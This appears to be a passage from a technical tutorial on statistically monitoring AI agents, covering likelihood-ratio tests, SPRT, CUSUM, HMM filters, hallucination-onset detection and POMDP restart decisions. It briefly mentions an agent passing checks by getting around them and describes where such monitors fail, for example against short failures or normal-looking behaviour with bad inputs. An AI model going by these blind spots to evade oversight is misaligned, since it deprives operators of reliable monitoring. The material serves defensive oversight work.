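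The lemma assumes that both models are right. If the reference model is wrong, the false alarm rate computed from it is wrong too, although the operator can still set the threshold from held-out normal runs. A wrong alternative model is harder to deal with, because the test is then optimal for detecting a different problem from the one the agent has. For example, sixty passes in a row give a log-likelihood ratio of about −2.8, which favors the reference model by 16 to 1. If the agent got those passes by finding a way around the check, this test still counts them as evidence of normal behavior, whereas the two-sided score would flag the run.

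A likelihood ratio of 14.6 also doesn't mean that the alternative is 14.6 times as probable as the reference model, because that depends on how common runs from the alternative are. Athanasopoulou and Hadjicostis (2008), in *Probability of Error Bounds for Failure Diagnosis and Classification*, minimize the overall probability of error by choosing the alternative when the likelihood ratio exceeds the prior probability of the reference model divided by that of the alternative. If one run in fifty comes from the alternative, the ratio has to exceed 49. The four-check run's ratio is lower, and the probability that the run came from the alternative is only 23 percent.

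### How often the comparison is wrong

Before using such a test, an operator may want to know how often it will choose the wrong model. With prior probabilities $w_0$ and $w_1$, each possible run contributes the smaller of its two weighted probabilities:

$$P(\text{error}) = \sum_{y} \min\{w_0 P_0(y),\; w_1 P_1(y)\}$$

For four checks and equal priors, this is 0.448, hardly better than a coin toss. Most four-check runs from the two-state model contain no breakdown, so they look just like runs from the reference model.

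The sum has $2^T$ terms, which is impractical for long runs. Athanasopoulou and Hadjicostis therefore derived an upper bound that is easier to compute. If only one of the models could have produced a run, the choice is certain to be right. If both could have, the more probable model has a probability of at least one half, so the chance of error is at most one half. This gives

$$P(\text{error}) \le \tfrac{1}{2}\,(1 - w_0 N_0 - w_1 N_1)$$

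where $N_0$ is the probability that the reference model produces a run that is impossible under the alternative, and $N_1$ is the reverse. To find these probabilities, Athanasopoulou and Hadjicostis build a Markov chain that tracks which states the other model could be in, and that moves permanently to an "inconsistent" state when no possibility remains. If both chains are sure to reach this state eventually, the bound falls to zero exponentially with the length of the run. In their example with two three-state models, a run takes on average 6.8 steps to become inconsistent with the second model if the first produced it, and 6.3 steps in the opposite case.

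The bound is useless for the running example because both models give a positive probability to every sequence of passes and failures. $N_0$ and $N_1$ are therefore zero, and the bound stays at one half however long the run is. The same happens whenever the modeler adds a small constant to every count to avoid zeros. The bound is informative when some behavior is impossible under one of the models, such as a call to a deletion tool by an agent with read-only permission.

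The error rate can go to zero even when the bound on it doesn't. In another example from Athanasopoulou and Hadjicostis, one model can produce every sequence that the other can, and the bound levels off at 0.25, but the error rate went to zero in simulations. *Classification Among Hidden Markov Models* (Akshay, Bazille and colleagues, 2019) covers this more general case, in which the classifier may use long-run frequencies as well as impossible sequences. It gives a more direct proof than earlier work that an algorithm can determine in polynomial time whether the probability of error tends to zero as the run grows. In the running example, the probability of error does tend to zero, because the long-run failure rates differ, at 10 and 27 percent.

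The error eventually vanishes, but the operator also needs to know how long to wait. In a hundred checks, the reference model produces about 10 failures, with a standard deviation of 3. The two-state model produces about 26, with a standard deviation of about 9, because the number depends on how long the agent spends in U. These ranges still overlap somewhat.

### Finding the step that went wrong

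A run's overall score can be normal even when one step is very improbable. Suppose the reference model gives a particular error code a probability of 0.0001 at each step, and the code appears once in an otherwise ordinary run of a hundred steps. That step lowers the score by about 0.09, or 1.4 standard deviations, well within the normal range. But the surprise at that step, defined as $-\log c_t$, is 9.2, compared with 2.3 for an ordinary failure and 0.1 for a pass.

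The operator can therefore examine the surprises one by one, or use the largest in each run as a second score. The threshold for this score must depend on the number of steps, because an event with a probability of 0.0001 per step occurs in about 1 percent of normal 100-step runs. The operator should compare the largest surprise in a new run with the largest surprises in held-out runs of similar length.

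For pass-or-fail checks, a signed measure is often more useful. Let $y_t$ be 1 for a failure and 0 for a pass, and let $p_t$ be the probability of failure that the model predicted from the earlier results. The one-step predictive residual is

$$r_t = \frac{y_t - p_t}{\sqrt{p_t(1-p_t)}}$$

If the model is right, each residual has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 whatever happened at earlier steps, so residuals at different steps are uncorrelated. Under the one-state model, a failure has a residual of 3 and a pass has a residual of −0.33.

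These residuals can separate the two runs that the score could not, both of which have sixty checks and six failures. The test multiplies each residual by the next one and adds up the products. If the model is right, the sum has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of about 7.7. For a run with six isolated failures, none of them at the first or last check, the sum is −6.8, which is within one standard deviation of the mean. For the run that ends with six failures in a row, it is 49.9, or 6.5 standard deviations above the mean. The sums don't follow a bell curve closely, so the threshold should again come from held-out or simulated runs. The residuals also show when the trouble started in the second run, since the large values all come from the last six steps.

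An HMM updates its predictions during a run, so large surprises tend to mark the start of a bad spell. In the four-check run, the two-state model's surprise at the three failures falls from 2.0 at step 2 to 1.4 and then to 0.8 at step 4, by which point the model gives failure a probability near one half. A large surprise shows where the observations departed from the predictions, but the mistake that caused this may have come earlier, at a step that looked normal.

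### Early tests on computer programs

Warrender, Forrest and Pearlmutter (1999) tried this kind of detector on ordinary computer programs in *Detecting Intrusions Using System Calls*. They recorded each program's system calls, which are requests to the operating system to do things such as read or write a file, and tried to detect attacks from changes in the order of the calls. The programs included a mail server, a login program and a print program, and the attacks included Trojan programs and attempts to exhaust a computer's memory. Each HMM had about as many hidden states as its program had distinct system calls, usually around 40. The researchers trained each HMM by Baum–Welch on normal traces until the likelihood of a second set of normal traces stopped improving.

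The detector flagged any single call in a program's trace that required a transition or an emission with a probability below a threshold. It did not use the likelihood of the whole trace, because that depends on the trace's length and is less suitable for monitoring a program as it runs. The thresholds tested ranged from 0.01 down to 0.0000001.

At a suitable threshold, the HMM detected 96.9 percent of the intrusions on average and missed only two traces, both from Trojan versions of the login program. But a much simpler method had the same detection rate. It stored every sequence of six calls from normal traces and raised an alarm when too many of the last twenty sequences were new. False alarm rates differed more between programs than between these methods. On the largest data set, training the HMM took about two months, while each of the other methods took a few hours. Warrender and colleagues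 concluded that the HMM was the most accurate on average but that the choice of data to monitor mattered more than the model.

The detection rate is somewhat generous because one flagged call anywhere in an intrusion counted as a detection. The attack on the print program consisted of 1,001 print jobs, and normal jobs in one of the two print data sets averaged about 1,100 calls. If the attack's jobs were as long, a detector that flagged one call in 100,000 at random would raise about eleven alarms during the attack. Chance detections are much less likely for the shorter attacks.

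The print program also shows how an HMM can waste its states. Print jobs differ mainly in how many times they repeat a read followed by a write, because documents differ in length. HMMs with random starting values used most of their states to describe this repetition and were less likely to recognize the attack. The researchers improved accuracy by setting up one state for reading and one for writing in advance, which left the other states free to describe the rest of the program. An HMM trained on an agent's log may have a similar problem if the log mostly records the agent opening one file after another.

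### A threshold that follows the task

Some of a robot's movements are more predictable than others. Park, Erickson and colleagues (2016), in *Multimodal Execution Monitoring for Anomaly Detection During Robot Manipulation*, used continuous observations such as force and sound to monitor a robot as it closed doors, pressed switches and fed yogurt to people. When the robot closes a microwave door, for example, the force rises until the latch gives way with a sharp click.

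Park and colleagues trained a separate HMM for each object or person, using only successful attempts. The hidden states had a fixed order and the chain could never move backwards, so the probabilities of the states showed how far the task had progressed. Even in successful attempts, the log-likelihood of the observations so far changed considerably as the task went on, so no fixed threshold suited every stage. Park and colleagues therefore grouped similar stages of progress and used a separate threshold for each:

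$$\tau = \mu - c\,\sigma$$

Here $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the log-likelihood in successful attempts at that stage, and the constant $c$ sets the sensitivity. In one trial, a rubber pad kept the microwave door from closing. The click came too early and too quietly, the force was lower than expected, and the log-likelihood soon fell below the threshold.

The pushing tests covered ten objects, with 307 normal attempts and 93 in which the researchers caused a problem. The feeding tests had six participants, each with 20 successful and 12 disrupted attempts. In both, the moving threshold detected more problems at any given false alarm rate than a fixed threshold or a rule that reacted to sudden drops in the log-likelihood. Combining the sensors also worked better than using any one of them. But these results come from highly repetitive tasks, with disruptions the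 researchers chose themselves. A coding agent's stages don't follow such a fixed order, so its progress would be harder to infer.

Later robot monitors kept the idea but changed how they set the threshold. *Recovering from External Disturbances in Online Manipulation through State-Dependent Revertive Recovery Policies* (2017) uses the same formula at each time step of a skill. *Towards Assistive Feeding with a General-Purpose Mobile Manipulator* (2016) replaces the formula with a classifier that takes the progress and the log-likelihood as inputs. *A Multimodal Anomaly Detector for Robot-Assisted Feeding* (2017) uses a neural network to predict the sensor signals, but its threshold still depends on the state of the task. All of these monitors judge the run repeatedly while it is in progress, so they have many chances to raise a false alarm (see the next section).

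A low likelihood also doesn't identify the cause of a problem. Park, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *A multimodal execution monitor with anomaly classification for robot-assisted feeding*, added a separate step to classify the cause. In tests with eight able-bodied participants, their monitor was 83 percent accurate at detecting problems and 81 percent accurate at identifying the causes of those it detected. When a man with severe quadriplegia used the system at home, it was 86 percent accurate at detecting problems but 54 percent accurate at identifying their causes.

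## Detecting a change while the agent is still running

To stop a failing agent in time, an operator has to test the run after every check instead of once at the end, and each test is another chance for a false alarm. Suppose the operator raises an alarm whenever the last three checks have all failed. If a normal agent fails each check independently with probability 0.1, the probability that three given checks all fail is 0.001. But a run of 100 checks contains 98 sets of three consecutive checks, so about 8 percent of normal runs raise at least one false alarm.

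The same problem affects tests that use all the checks so far. A threshold that flags 1 percent of normal runs at check 50 is right if the operator tests only then. If the operator also tests at checks 10, 20, 30 and 40, a run that looks abnormal at any of those points sets off an alarm, even if it would have looked normal by check 50. The overall false alarm rate is less than the sum of the separate rates, because the tests share much of their data. But if the operator keeps testing at a fixed 1 percent level and the run never ends, a false alarm is certain eventually.

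### Wald's sequential probability ratio test

In the 1940s Abraham Wald designed a test for data that arrive one observation at a time. His sequential probability ratio test (SPRT) tracks the log-likelihood ratio $\Lambda_t$ between an alternative model and the reference model, and it stops when the ratio reaches either of two thresholds. If checks are independent and the failure probability is 0.1 under the reference model and 0.6 under the alternative, each failure again adds 1.79 to the score and each pass subtracts 0.81. The test continues while

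$$A < \Lambda_t < B, \qquad A = \log\frac{\beta}{1-\alpha}, \quad B = \log\frac{1-\beta}{\alpha}$$

Here $\alpha$ is the acceptable probability of choosing the alternative when the reference model is right, and $\beta$ is the acceptable probability of the opposite error. The actual error rates differ slightly from these because the score usually ends a little past a threshold. With $\alpha = 0.005$ and $\beta = 0.05$, the thresholds are −2.99 and 5.25. Three failures at the start of a run are enough to choose the alternative, and four passes are enough to accept the reference model.

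*On the Sequential Probability Ratio Test in Hidden Markov Models* (Darwin and Kiefer, 2022) gives Wald's formula for the average length of the test: the average score at stopping divided by the average change in score per step. When the alternative is right, a check adds 0.6 × 1.79 − 0.4 × 0.81 = 0.75 on average, and the formula gives about 6.4 checks. When the reference model is right, the average change is −0.55, and the formula gives about 5.4 checks.

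A monitor can keep watching an agent that looks normal, so it doesn't need the lower threshold. If it raises an alarm when $\Lambda_t$ reaches $\log(1/\alpha)$, the probability of a false alarm during a normal run is at most $\alpha$, however long the run is. This is because each sequence of observations that ends at the first alarm is at most $\alpha$ times as probable under the reference model as under the alternative. No such sequence is the beginning of another, so their probabilities under the alternative add up to at most 1, and their probabilities under the reference model add up to at most $\alpha$. The argument doesn't require independent observations, so it also holds when both models are HMMs. With a threshold of log 200 = 5.30, the probability of a false alarm is at most 0.5 percent per run.

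The one-sided test still assumes that a single model generates the whole run. If an agent passes twenty checks and then breaks down, the score is −16.2 at that point. Rising by 0.75 per check, the score takes about 29 more checks to reach 5.30.

### Page's CUSUM

E. S. Page solved this problem in 1954 with the cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which never lets the score fall below zero:

$$S_t = \max\left(0,\; S_{t-1} + \log\frac{P_1(y_t)}{P_0(y_t)}\right), \qquad S_0 = 0$$

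The alarm goes off when $S_t$ reaches a threshold $h$. This is equivalent to starting a new one-sided Wald test at every step and raising the alarm as soon as any test reaches $h$. Passes from before the change can therefore no longer cancel out evidence of it.

| Step | Result | Total without resets | CUSUM score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | pass | −0.81 | 0 |
| 2 | fail | 0.98 | 1.79 |
| 3 | pass | 0.17 | 0.98 |
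| 4 | pass | −0.64 | 0.17 |
| 5 | pass | −1.45 | 0 |
| 6 | fail | 0.34 | 1.79 |
| 7 | fail | 2.13 | 3.58 |
| 8 | pass | 1.32 | 2.77 |
| 9 | fail | 3.11 | 4.56 |
| 10 | fail | 4.90 | 6.36 |

With a threshold of 5.30, the CUSUM raises an alarm at step 10, while the total without resets is still below the threshold. The score was last at zero after step 5, so the most likely start of the trouble is step 6. The pass at step 8 lowers the score without erasing the earlier evidence, whereas a rule that requires three failures in a row would restart its count.

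Starting from zero, the score reaches 5.38 on the third consecutive failure, which is just enough to reach the threshold. Dividing the threshold by the average gain of 0.75 gives an estimated delay of about seven steps after a change. An exact calculation gives 6.8 steps if the score is at zero when the change happens. The table compares three thresholds for the same two failure rates.

| Threshold | Consecutive failures needed from zero | Average checks between false alarms | Normal 100-check runs with a false alarm | Average delay in checks |
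|---|---|---|---|---|
| log 20 = 3.00 | 2 | 100 | 63% | 4.2 |
| log 200 = 5.30 | 3 | 760 | 12% | 6.8 |
| log 2,000 = 7.60 | 5 | 12,000 | 0.8% | 10.5 |

Moving from the lowest threshold to the highest makes false alarms about 120 times rarer and adds only about six checks to the delay. The time between false alarms grows exponentially with the threshold, while the delay grows in proportion to it. The average time between false alarms is at least $e^h$, which here is 20, 200 or 2,000 checks. Unlike the one-sided Wald test, a CUSUM is certain to raise a false alarm eventually, because it keeps starting new tests. How many false alarms are acceptable depends on their consequences, which the next section covers.

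These delays assume that the failure rate rises to 0.6. If it rises only to 0.3, the score changes by 0.3 × 1.79 − 0.7 × 0.81 = −0.03 per check on average, so an alarm depends on a chance cluster of failures. A CUSUM designed for an increase to 0.3 would gain an average of 0.15 per check and take about 34 checks to reach 5.30. An operator can run both CUSUMs side by side to detect both sizes of change, but each will contribute false alarms.

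If U has no path back to R, the alarm can instead use the belief in U, but calculating that belief requires the probability of a breakdown at each step. For the run pass, fail, fail, fail, the final belief is 0.95 if that probability is 0.05 and 0.64 if it is 0.005. The CUSUM ends at 5.38 in either case. The CUSUM is more convenient when nobody knows how often agents break down, but its score isn't the probability that the agent has broken down.

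### Replacing independent checks with two HMM filters

Real failures come in clusters even when an agent is working as well as usual, as in the running two-state example. A CUSUM that assumes the checks are independent would often raise false alarms during these clusters.

To allow for the clusters, the monitor runs one HMM filter with the parameters from before the change and another with the parameters from after it. Each filter gives a predictive probability $c_t$ for the new observation, and the CUSUM adds the logarithm of their ratio:

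$$S_t = \max\left(0,\; S_{t-1} + \log\frac{c_t^{(1)}}{c_t^{(0)}}\right)$$

When the score returns to zero, both filters keep their beliefs and carry on. The value of a failure now depends on what came before it. Suppose the probability of moving from R to U rises from 0.05 to 0.20 and nothing else changes. If each filter starts from its own long-run shares of R and U, the four checks in the example add the following amounts before any reset:

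| Step | Result | Independent checks, 0.1 to 0.6 | Two HMM filters, breakdowns 0.05 to 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | pass | −0.81 | −0.26 |
| 2 | fail | 1.79 | 0.59 |
| 3 | fail | 1.79 | 0.28 |
| 4 | fail | 1.79 | 0.07 |

After the reset at step 1, the CUSUM based on the two filters reaches only 0.93. The failure at step 2 raises it because it suggests that a bad spell has begun, and bad spells are more common after the change. The later failures add little because, under both models, an unreliable agent is likely to keep failing. In the previous section, each failure added more than the last because only the alternative model had an unreliable state.

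The HMM version avoids alarms about ordinary bad spells, but it needs a lot of data to detect that they have become more frequent. Even an observer who could see the hidden states would learn about the change only from steps that start in R. After the change the agent is in R a third of the time, so the average evidence per step is

$$\tfrac{1}{3}\left(0.2 \log\frac{0.20}{0.05} + 0.8 \log\frac{0.80}{0.95}\right) = 0.047$$

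Passes and failures cannot carry more information about the change than the states do. At 0.047 per step, a score takes about 114 steps to reach 5.30, so the real delay would be at least about that long. If most runs are shorter than that, the operator has to carry the score over from one run to the next and restart both filters at the beginning of each run.

### How good these tests can be

For independent observations, Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz proved in 1948 that any test with error rates at least as low as the SPRT's needs at least as many observations on average, whichever model is right. Their proof fails when observations depend on one another. Fuh (2003), in *SPRT and CUSUM in Hidden Markov Models*, described the HMM case as a long-standing open problem and gave an approximate answer by showing that, as the thresholds grow, the SPRT's average number of observations stays within a fixed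 amount of the smallest possible.

Fuh's result for the CUSUM extends one that Gary Lorden proved for independent observations in 1971. Let $\gamma$ be the average number of steps between false alarms, and let $K$ be the average log-likelihood ratio gained per step after the change. For large $\gamma$, no detector can have a worst-case average delay much below

$$\frac{\log \gamma}{K}$$

and the CUSUM achieves this. "Worst-case" means that the change comes at the least favorable time, after the least favorable history. The formula also explains the trade-off in the table above: in the independent example, $K$ is 0.75, so making false alarms ten times rarer costs about 2.3/0.75, or three, extra checks. The result covers only the leading term, so it doesn't show that the CUSUM is the best choice at a low threshold.

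The theorems also require both models to be fully known, including the one after the change. Each hidden chain must be able to reach every state from every other, without being locked into a fixed cycle, and must start from its long-run distribution. For each observation, the matrix that combines transition and emission probabilities must be invertible, and certain averages of the observations must be finite. The running example meets these conditions, but a model in which an unreliable agent never recovers does not, because the chain can't leave U. The operator can still treat a permanent breakdown as a change in parameters between two models that each meet the conditions.

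In practice, estimating the parameters is the larger difficulty. The theorems don't protect against errors in these estimates, so if the reference model's failure rate is too low, normal runs will push the score up and false alarms will be more frequent than $e^h$ implies.

### When one run cannot settle the question

Waiting for more observations helps only if they keep adding evidence. In *Distinguishing Hidden Markov Chains*, Kiefer and Sistla (2016) showed that a monitor that sees a single sequence can identify which of two known HMMs produced it, with arbitrarily small error probability, exactly when the total variation distance between the models is 1. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two models give to the same event, so at distance 1 some event is certain under one model and has probability zero under the other. A polynomial-time algorithm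 can check whether the distance is 1.

Two different models can still fail the test. In one of Kiefer and Sistla's examples, both models produce one symbol for a while and then another forever, and they differ only in how soon the switch tends to come. An agent that breaks down once and never recovers is similar. One model might give the breakdown a probability of 0.05 per step and the other 0.20. A run contains at most one breakdown, and nothing after it helps show which probability was right, so the error rate cannot fall to zero even if the run goes on forever. With many separate runs, the operator can compare breakdown times and tell the models apart.

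When the models are distinguishable, evidence accumulates quickly enough for practical monitors. Kiefer and Sistla constructed one that decides which model generated the run after a fixed number of observations proportional to $\log(1/\varepsilon)$, where $\varepsilon$ is the permitted error probability. Reducing the error from 1 percent to 0.1 percent takes only 50 percent more observations. They also constructed a monitor with one-sided error, which suits supervision better. It is certain to raise an alarm eventually if the faulty model generates the run, and the average wait is also at most proportional to $\log(1/\varepsilon)$. If the normal model generates the run, the probability of a false alarm at any point is at most $\varepsilon$.

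The waiting time depends on how quickly the log-likelihood ratio grows. Darwin and Kiefer proved that its average growth per step settles to a limit in almost every run. The limit can differ between runs, but if the two models together have $m$ states, there are at most $m^2+1$ possible values. When the limit is finite and not zero, the SPRT's average duration for small error rates is approximately

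$$\frac{\log(1/\alpha)}{|\ell|}$$

where $\ell$ is the growth rate and $\alpha$ the permitted probability of wrongly choosing the model that in fact produced the run. This generalizes Wald's formula to HMMs.

Darwin and Kiefer give an example of a slow case, using HMMs of sleep in healthy and diseased people, fitted to brain recordings divided into 30-second intervals. The growth rate is about 0.008 per interval. At that rate, reaching an error probability of 1 percent takes about 576 intervals, or nearly five hours of sleep.

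A growth rate of zero is worse, because the test may never stop. In another of their examples, the first observation determines what happens next, and half the time the likelihood ratio then stays at 1.5 forever. A test with error limits of 25 percent stops only when the ratio reaches 3 or 1/3, so in those cases it never stops. The growth rate can also be infinite, because an observation may be impossible under one of the models.

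Growth rates are hard to compute exactly in general, though Darwin and Kiefer give a polynomial-time method for HMMs in which the current state and the observation determine the next state. For other models, an operator can simulate long runs from the model of the feared fault and measure the average gain. If the runs settle at different rates, a single average delay will be misleading.

### When nobody knows what the failure will look like

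All these tests require a model of the agent after the change. *Sequential One-Sided Hypothesis Testing of Markov Chains* (Fields, Javidi and Shekhar, 2025) replaces that model with an estimate that improves during the run. Before each observation, the test uses the earlier ones to estimate the probability of every possible next symbol. After the observation, it divides the estimated probability of the observed symbol by its probability under the reference model. It multiplies these ratios together and rejects the reference model when the product reaches $1/\alpha$.

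For independent checks, a simple estimate of the failure probability is (failures so far + 1/2) / (checks so far + 1). After six failures in ten checks, this gives 6.5/11 = 0.59. The chance of ever raising a false alarm is still at most $\alpha$, as long as each estimate is made before the result it predicts is known and its probabilities sum to 1.

The monitor needs time to learn what the new behavior looks like. Fields and colleagues show that the test still asymptotically matches the speed of an SPRT given the alternative from the start, if the gap between the estimator's total loss and that of the best fixed model in hindsight grows only with the logarithm of the number of observations. They prove this for Markov chains whose states are visible. The limit on false alarms also applies to an HMM reference model, since it requires only predictive probabilities, but their result about speed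 does not cover that case. The test also checks for a difference that is present from the first observation, so detecting a later change requires starting new tests during the run, as a CUSUM does.

### Detecting when a language model starts to hallucinate

*Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (Itkin, 2026) applies change detection within a single answer from a language model. Each token, a word or part of a word, is either faithful to the source documents or hallucinated, meaning made up by the model. Itkin estimated the transition probabilities between these states from human labels. A faithful token is followed by a hallucinated one with probability 0.004, and a hallucinated token by another with probability 0.907, so a hallucinated passage lasts about 11 tokens on average. Allowing the state to depend on the previous four tokens instead of one improved the log-likelihood by only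 about 1 percent.

Itkin models the problem as a two-state HMM whose observations are 33 measurements per token, including the probabilities that the language model gave to its own words. The best detector, however, feeds the measurements to a recurrent neural network instead of an HMM filter. The network estimates the log-odds that the current token is hallucinated, and a CUSUM accumulates these log-odds.

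The test set had 2,700 answers, of which 943 contained a hallucination. Itkin set each detector to average 100 faithful tokens between false alarms.

| Detector | Average delay when it detected the onset | Share of onsets detected |
|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier, one token at a time | 30.8 tokens | 31% |
| Boosted decision trees, one token at a time | 17.9 tokens | 40% |
| Recurrent network with a threshold | 13.4 tokens | 30% |
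| Recurrent network with a CUSUM | 11.5 tokens | 24% |

The recurrent CUSUM was the fastest when it detected an onset, but it also missed the most onsets. If each missed onset counts as a delay lasting to the end of the answer, the average delay is 56 to 66 tokens. Itkin attributes about two-thirds of the speed advantage over the linear classifier to a better score for each token. Adding a CUSUM to the decision trees shortened the delay by another 4.5 tokens, and the further benefit of the recurrent network could have been due to chance.

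A CUSUM that modeled the 33 measurements with normal distributions took about 41 tokens to detect the change, longer than the linear classifier, which didn't accumulate evidence. Accumulating evidence doesn't help if the underlying probabilities are wrong, and an HMM with badly chosen emission probabilities would have the same problem.

One false alarm per 100 tokens is also a high rate. Answers average about 120 tokens, so this means about 1.2 false alarms for every answer without a hallucination, although several may fall in the same answer. Itkin notes that limiting false alarms to 1 percent of such answers would require a rate per token about a hundred times lower. The detectors would then miss even more onsets or react later.

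Lorden's formula gives a shortest possible delay of about 1.3 tokens, based on an estimated 3.5 units of evidence per token. Itkin considers the 3.5 figure optimistic because it treats tokens as independent once the state is known, although some of the measurements span several tokens. The network's score provided only 0.78 units per token, and recalibrating it or adding new measurements made little difference.

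### CUSUM on an agent's telemetry

*Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (Dubey, 2026) monitors whole agent runs without an HMM. At each step, small recurrent networks trained only on healthy runs predict the content of the agent's output, the uncertainty of its tokens, and its actions. A separate CUSUM for each of these accumulates the prediction error after subtracting a fixed allowance, and the highest of the three scores determines whether the monitor raises an alarm. Because these scores are not log-likelihood ratios, Fuh's results don't apply to them.

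Dubey sets the threshold using the highest score that each held-out healthy run reaches at any step. This accounts for repeated testing within a run, and it would work equally well for an HMM-based CUSUM.

The study covers 2,823 runs, and Dubey deliberately introduced the fault in most of the failed ones. Across nine sets of runs, the monitor caught between 48 and 100 percent of agents stuck in a loop, but at most 20 percent of those that had received the wrong document. An agent can behave normally while using bad information, so a monitor of its behavior has little to detect.

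Accumulating evidence helped most when failures lasted a long time. The recurrent monitor's detection rate was 40 percentage points higher than that of a simpler distance measure when at least nine steps followed the start of the failure, but only 9 points higher when there were three or fewer. On an outside collection of 1,882 runs, 61 percent of failures ended within three steps. The monitor's scores still tended to rank failed runs above healthy ones, but with the threshold set for a 5 percent false alarm rate, it detected only 4.8 percent of failures, about as many as random alarms would have.

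The monitor also needs to be calibrated to normal behavior in each deployment. After calibration on one language model, it raised false alarms on 75 percent of another model's healthy runs and ranked failed runs no better than chance. Recalibrating it on the second model restored good performance. An HMM reference model could fail in the same way, since a different agent may have different failure and transition probabilities even on the same tasks.

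For some failures, a direct check works better than a statistical alarm. In one comparison, the monitor caught 54 percent of failures and wrongly flagged 11 of 63 correct runs. Programs that recomputed the agent's totals and checked that it had made every required tool call caught 96 percent of failures and flagged none of the correct runs. Such programs require a definition of a correct result, so they can't cover every task. Where they are available, their results are also better observations for an HMM than general signs of unusual behavior.

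### Monitoring across many runs

Some changes, such as an update to the language model, affect every run at once. In *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, Xie (2026) argues that operators should monitor deployed systems for such changes. This position paper proposes a general method but contains no experiments and does not build an HMM.

Xie proposes treating each completed interaction as one step, which the operator scores for something that matters, such as the rate of hallucinations or refusals. A detection statistic, such as a CUSUM, then tracks the score across interactions. Xie warns that these scores are not independent, because users react to earlier answers and tool results feed into later prompts. The monitor should therefore look for a change in the distribution of each score given the past. Predictive probabilities from an HMM filter are one way to do that.

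An alarm at this level might lead to an audit, human review or the suspension of a feature. Xie adds that guarantees based on the old behavior may no longer hold after such a change and may have to be rebuilt. For an HMM detector, this means collecting new accepted runs, refitting the reference model and resetting the threshold. Until then, the old model may flag the system's new normal behavior as a fault.

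## Deciding when to inspect, continue or stop

The thresholds in the previous sections limit how often a detector raises a false alarm. Whether to act on an alarm also depends on how much time or work the action would lose and how much harm it would prevent. An operator should restart on weak evidence if a restart takes a minute and a broken agent can delete a customer's files, but should require much stronger evidence if a restart throws away a day's work. A POMDP includes these losses in the model and calculates the threshold from them.

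Smallwood and Sondik illustrated their method with machine maintenance, where the hidden state is the machine's condition. Monahan (1982), in *A Survey of Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, describes a general two-state version that covers many of the maintenance models of the time. The machine is in good or bad condition. In each period a good machine may turn bad, and a bad one stays bad until someone repairs it. The operator can do nothing and perhaps learn a little from the machine's output, pay to inspect the machine, or pay to repair it. A repaired machine may deteriorate at once, but the probability that it is bad after a repair doesn't depend on its condition before.

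Restarting an agent has the same effect in the running example. The predicted belief in U returns to 0.05 whether or not the agent was reliable.

### Updating the belief after an action

In a POMDP, the belief update is the HMM filter with transition and emission probabilities that depend on the action. If the belief is $q(s)$, the operator takes action $a$, and observation $o$ follows, the new belief is

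$$q_{a,o}(s') = \frac{P(o \mid s', a) \sum_s P(s' \mid s, a)\, q(s)}{P(o \mid q, a)}$$

The denominator is the probability of the observation, as in the ordinary filter. A pure inspection changes only the emission probabilities, while a restart changes the transition probabilities.

This belief is all the operator needs to remember about the run. Given the current state, future states, observations and rewards don't depend on the earlier history. Two histories that lead to the same belief therefore give every future plan the same expected reward, and the operator can use the update to compute the next belief without the history. Åström is the usual reference for this result. Monahan credits Striebel with proving it for a wide class of control problems and places Åström's work at about the same time.

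An operator can treat a POMDP as an ordinary Markov decision process whose state is the belief. But there are infinitely many beliefs, so the operator can't list the best action for each. This approach also works only if the model is right. For example, if an agent's third failure repeats its second, the belief leaves out something the operator should remember.

### Why the value is made of straight lines

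Let $V_n(q)$ be the highest expected total reward with $n$ steps left. The operator receives the immediate reward and then continues in the best way from whatever belief results:

$$V_n(q) = \max_a \left\{ \sum_s r(s,a)\, q(s) + \sum_o P(o \mid q, a)\, V_{n-1}(q_{a,o}) \right\}$$

With no steps left, the value is zero. With one step left, each action's value is the average of its rewards across states, weighted by the belief. This average is linear in the belief, so $V_1$ is the maximum of a set of linear functions, one for each action.

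Suppose that $V_{n-1}$ is also a maximum of linear functions, each with a list of coefficients $\alpha(s)$, one per state. The belief update divides by $P(o \mid q, a)$, but the recursion multiplies by the same quantity, so the two cancel:

$$P(o \mid q, a)\, V_{n-1}(q_{a,o}) = \max_\alpha \sum_{s'} \alpha(s')\, P(o \mid s', a) \sum_s P(s' \mid s, a)\, q(s)$$

Each $\alpha$ gives a linear function of $q$. Adding these functions over the observations and taking the best action gives another maximum of linear functions. By induction, the value is piecewise linear for any finite number of steps. It is also convex, because a maximum of linear functions never bends downwards.

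Each linear piece is the value of a complete plan, which consists of a first action and a rule for what to do after each possible observation. If action $a$ comes first and the plan with coefficients $\alpha_o$ follows observation $o$, the coefficients of the new piece are

$$\alpha(s) = r(s,a) + \sum_o \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s, a)\, P(o \mid s', a)\, \alpha_o(s')$$

Each linear piece of the value function represents a plan, and its coefficients give the plan's expected reward from each starting state. The program stores the plan's first action with the piece. To act, the operator evaluates all the pieces at the current belief and takes the action stored with the piece that has the highest value.

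### The running example with one and two steps left

Suppose a step of work has a reward of 1 if the agent is reliable and −4 if it is unreliable. Restarting has a reward of −1 and uses up a step. The operator chooses just before each step, so the choice depends on the predicted belief in U, written $b$ from here on. If the operator continues, the agent's state at that step determines both the reward and the probability of failing the check. The state may then change before the next step. Monahan notes that authors order these events differently, which slightly changes the update formula but leaves the models equivalent.

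With one step left, continuing is worth $(1-b) - 4b = 1 - 5b$ and restarting is worth −1. Restarting is better when $b$ is above 0.40. For any reward $g$ in R, loss $L$ in U and restart cost $c$, the threshold is

$$b^* = \frac{g + c}{g + L}$$

With two steps left, there are six plans to compare.

| First step | Second step after a pass | Second step after a failure | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|
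| Continue | Continue | Continue | $1.75 - 9.25b$ |
| Continue | Continue | Restart | $1.575 - 7.575b$ |
| Continue | Restart | Continue | $0.175 - 6.675b$ |
| Continue | Restart | Restart | $-5b$ |
| Restart | Continue (no check) | Continue (no check) | $-0.25$ |
| Restart | Restart (no check) | Restart (no check) | $-2$ |

The second line comes from the plan's value in each hidden state. If the agent is reliable, it earns 1 now. With probability 0.9 it passes, and the next step is worth 0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 4 = 0.75. With probability 0.1 it fails, and the operator restarts it, which subtracts 1. The plan is therefore worth 1 + 0.675 − 0.1 = 1.575. If the agent is unreliable, the plan is worth −4 + 0.4 × (−3.5) + 0.6 × (−1) = −6. The plan's value is the straight line from 1.575 at $b = 0$ to −6 at $b = 1$.

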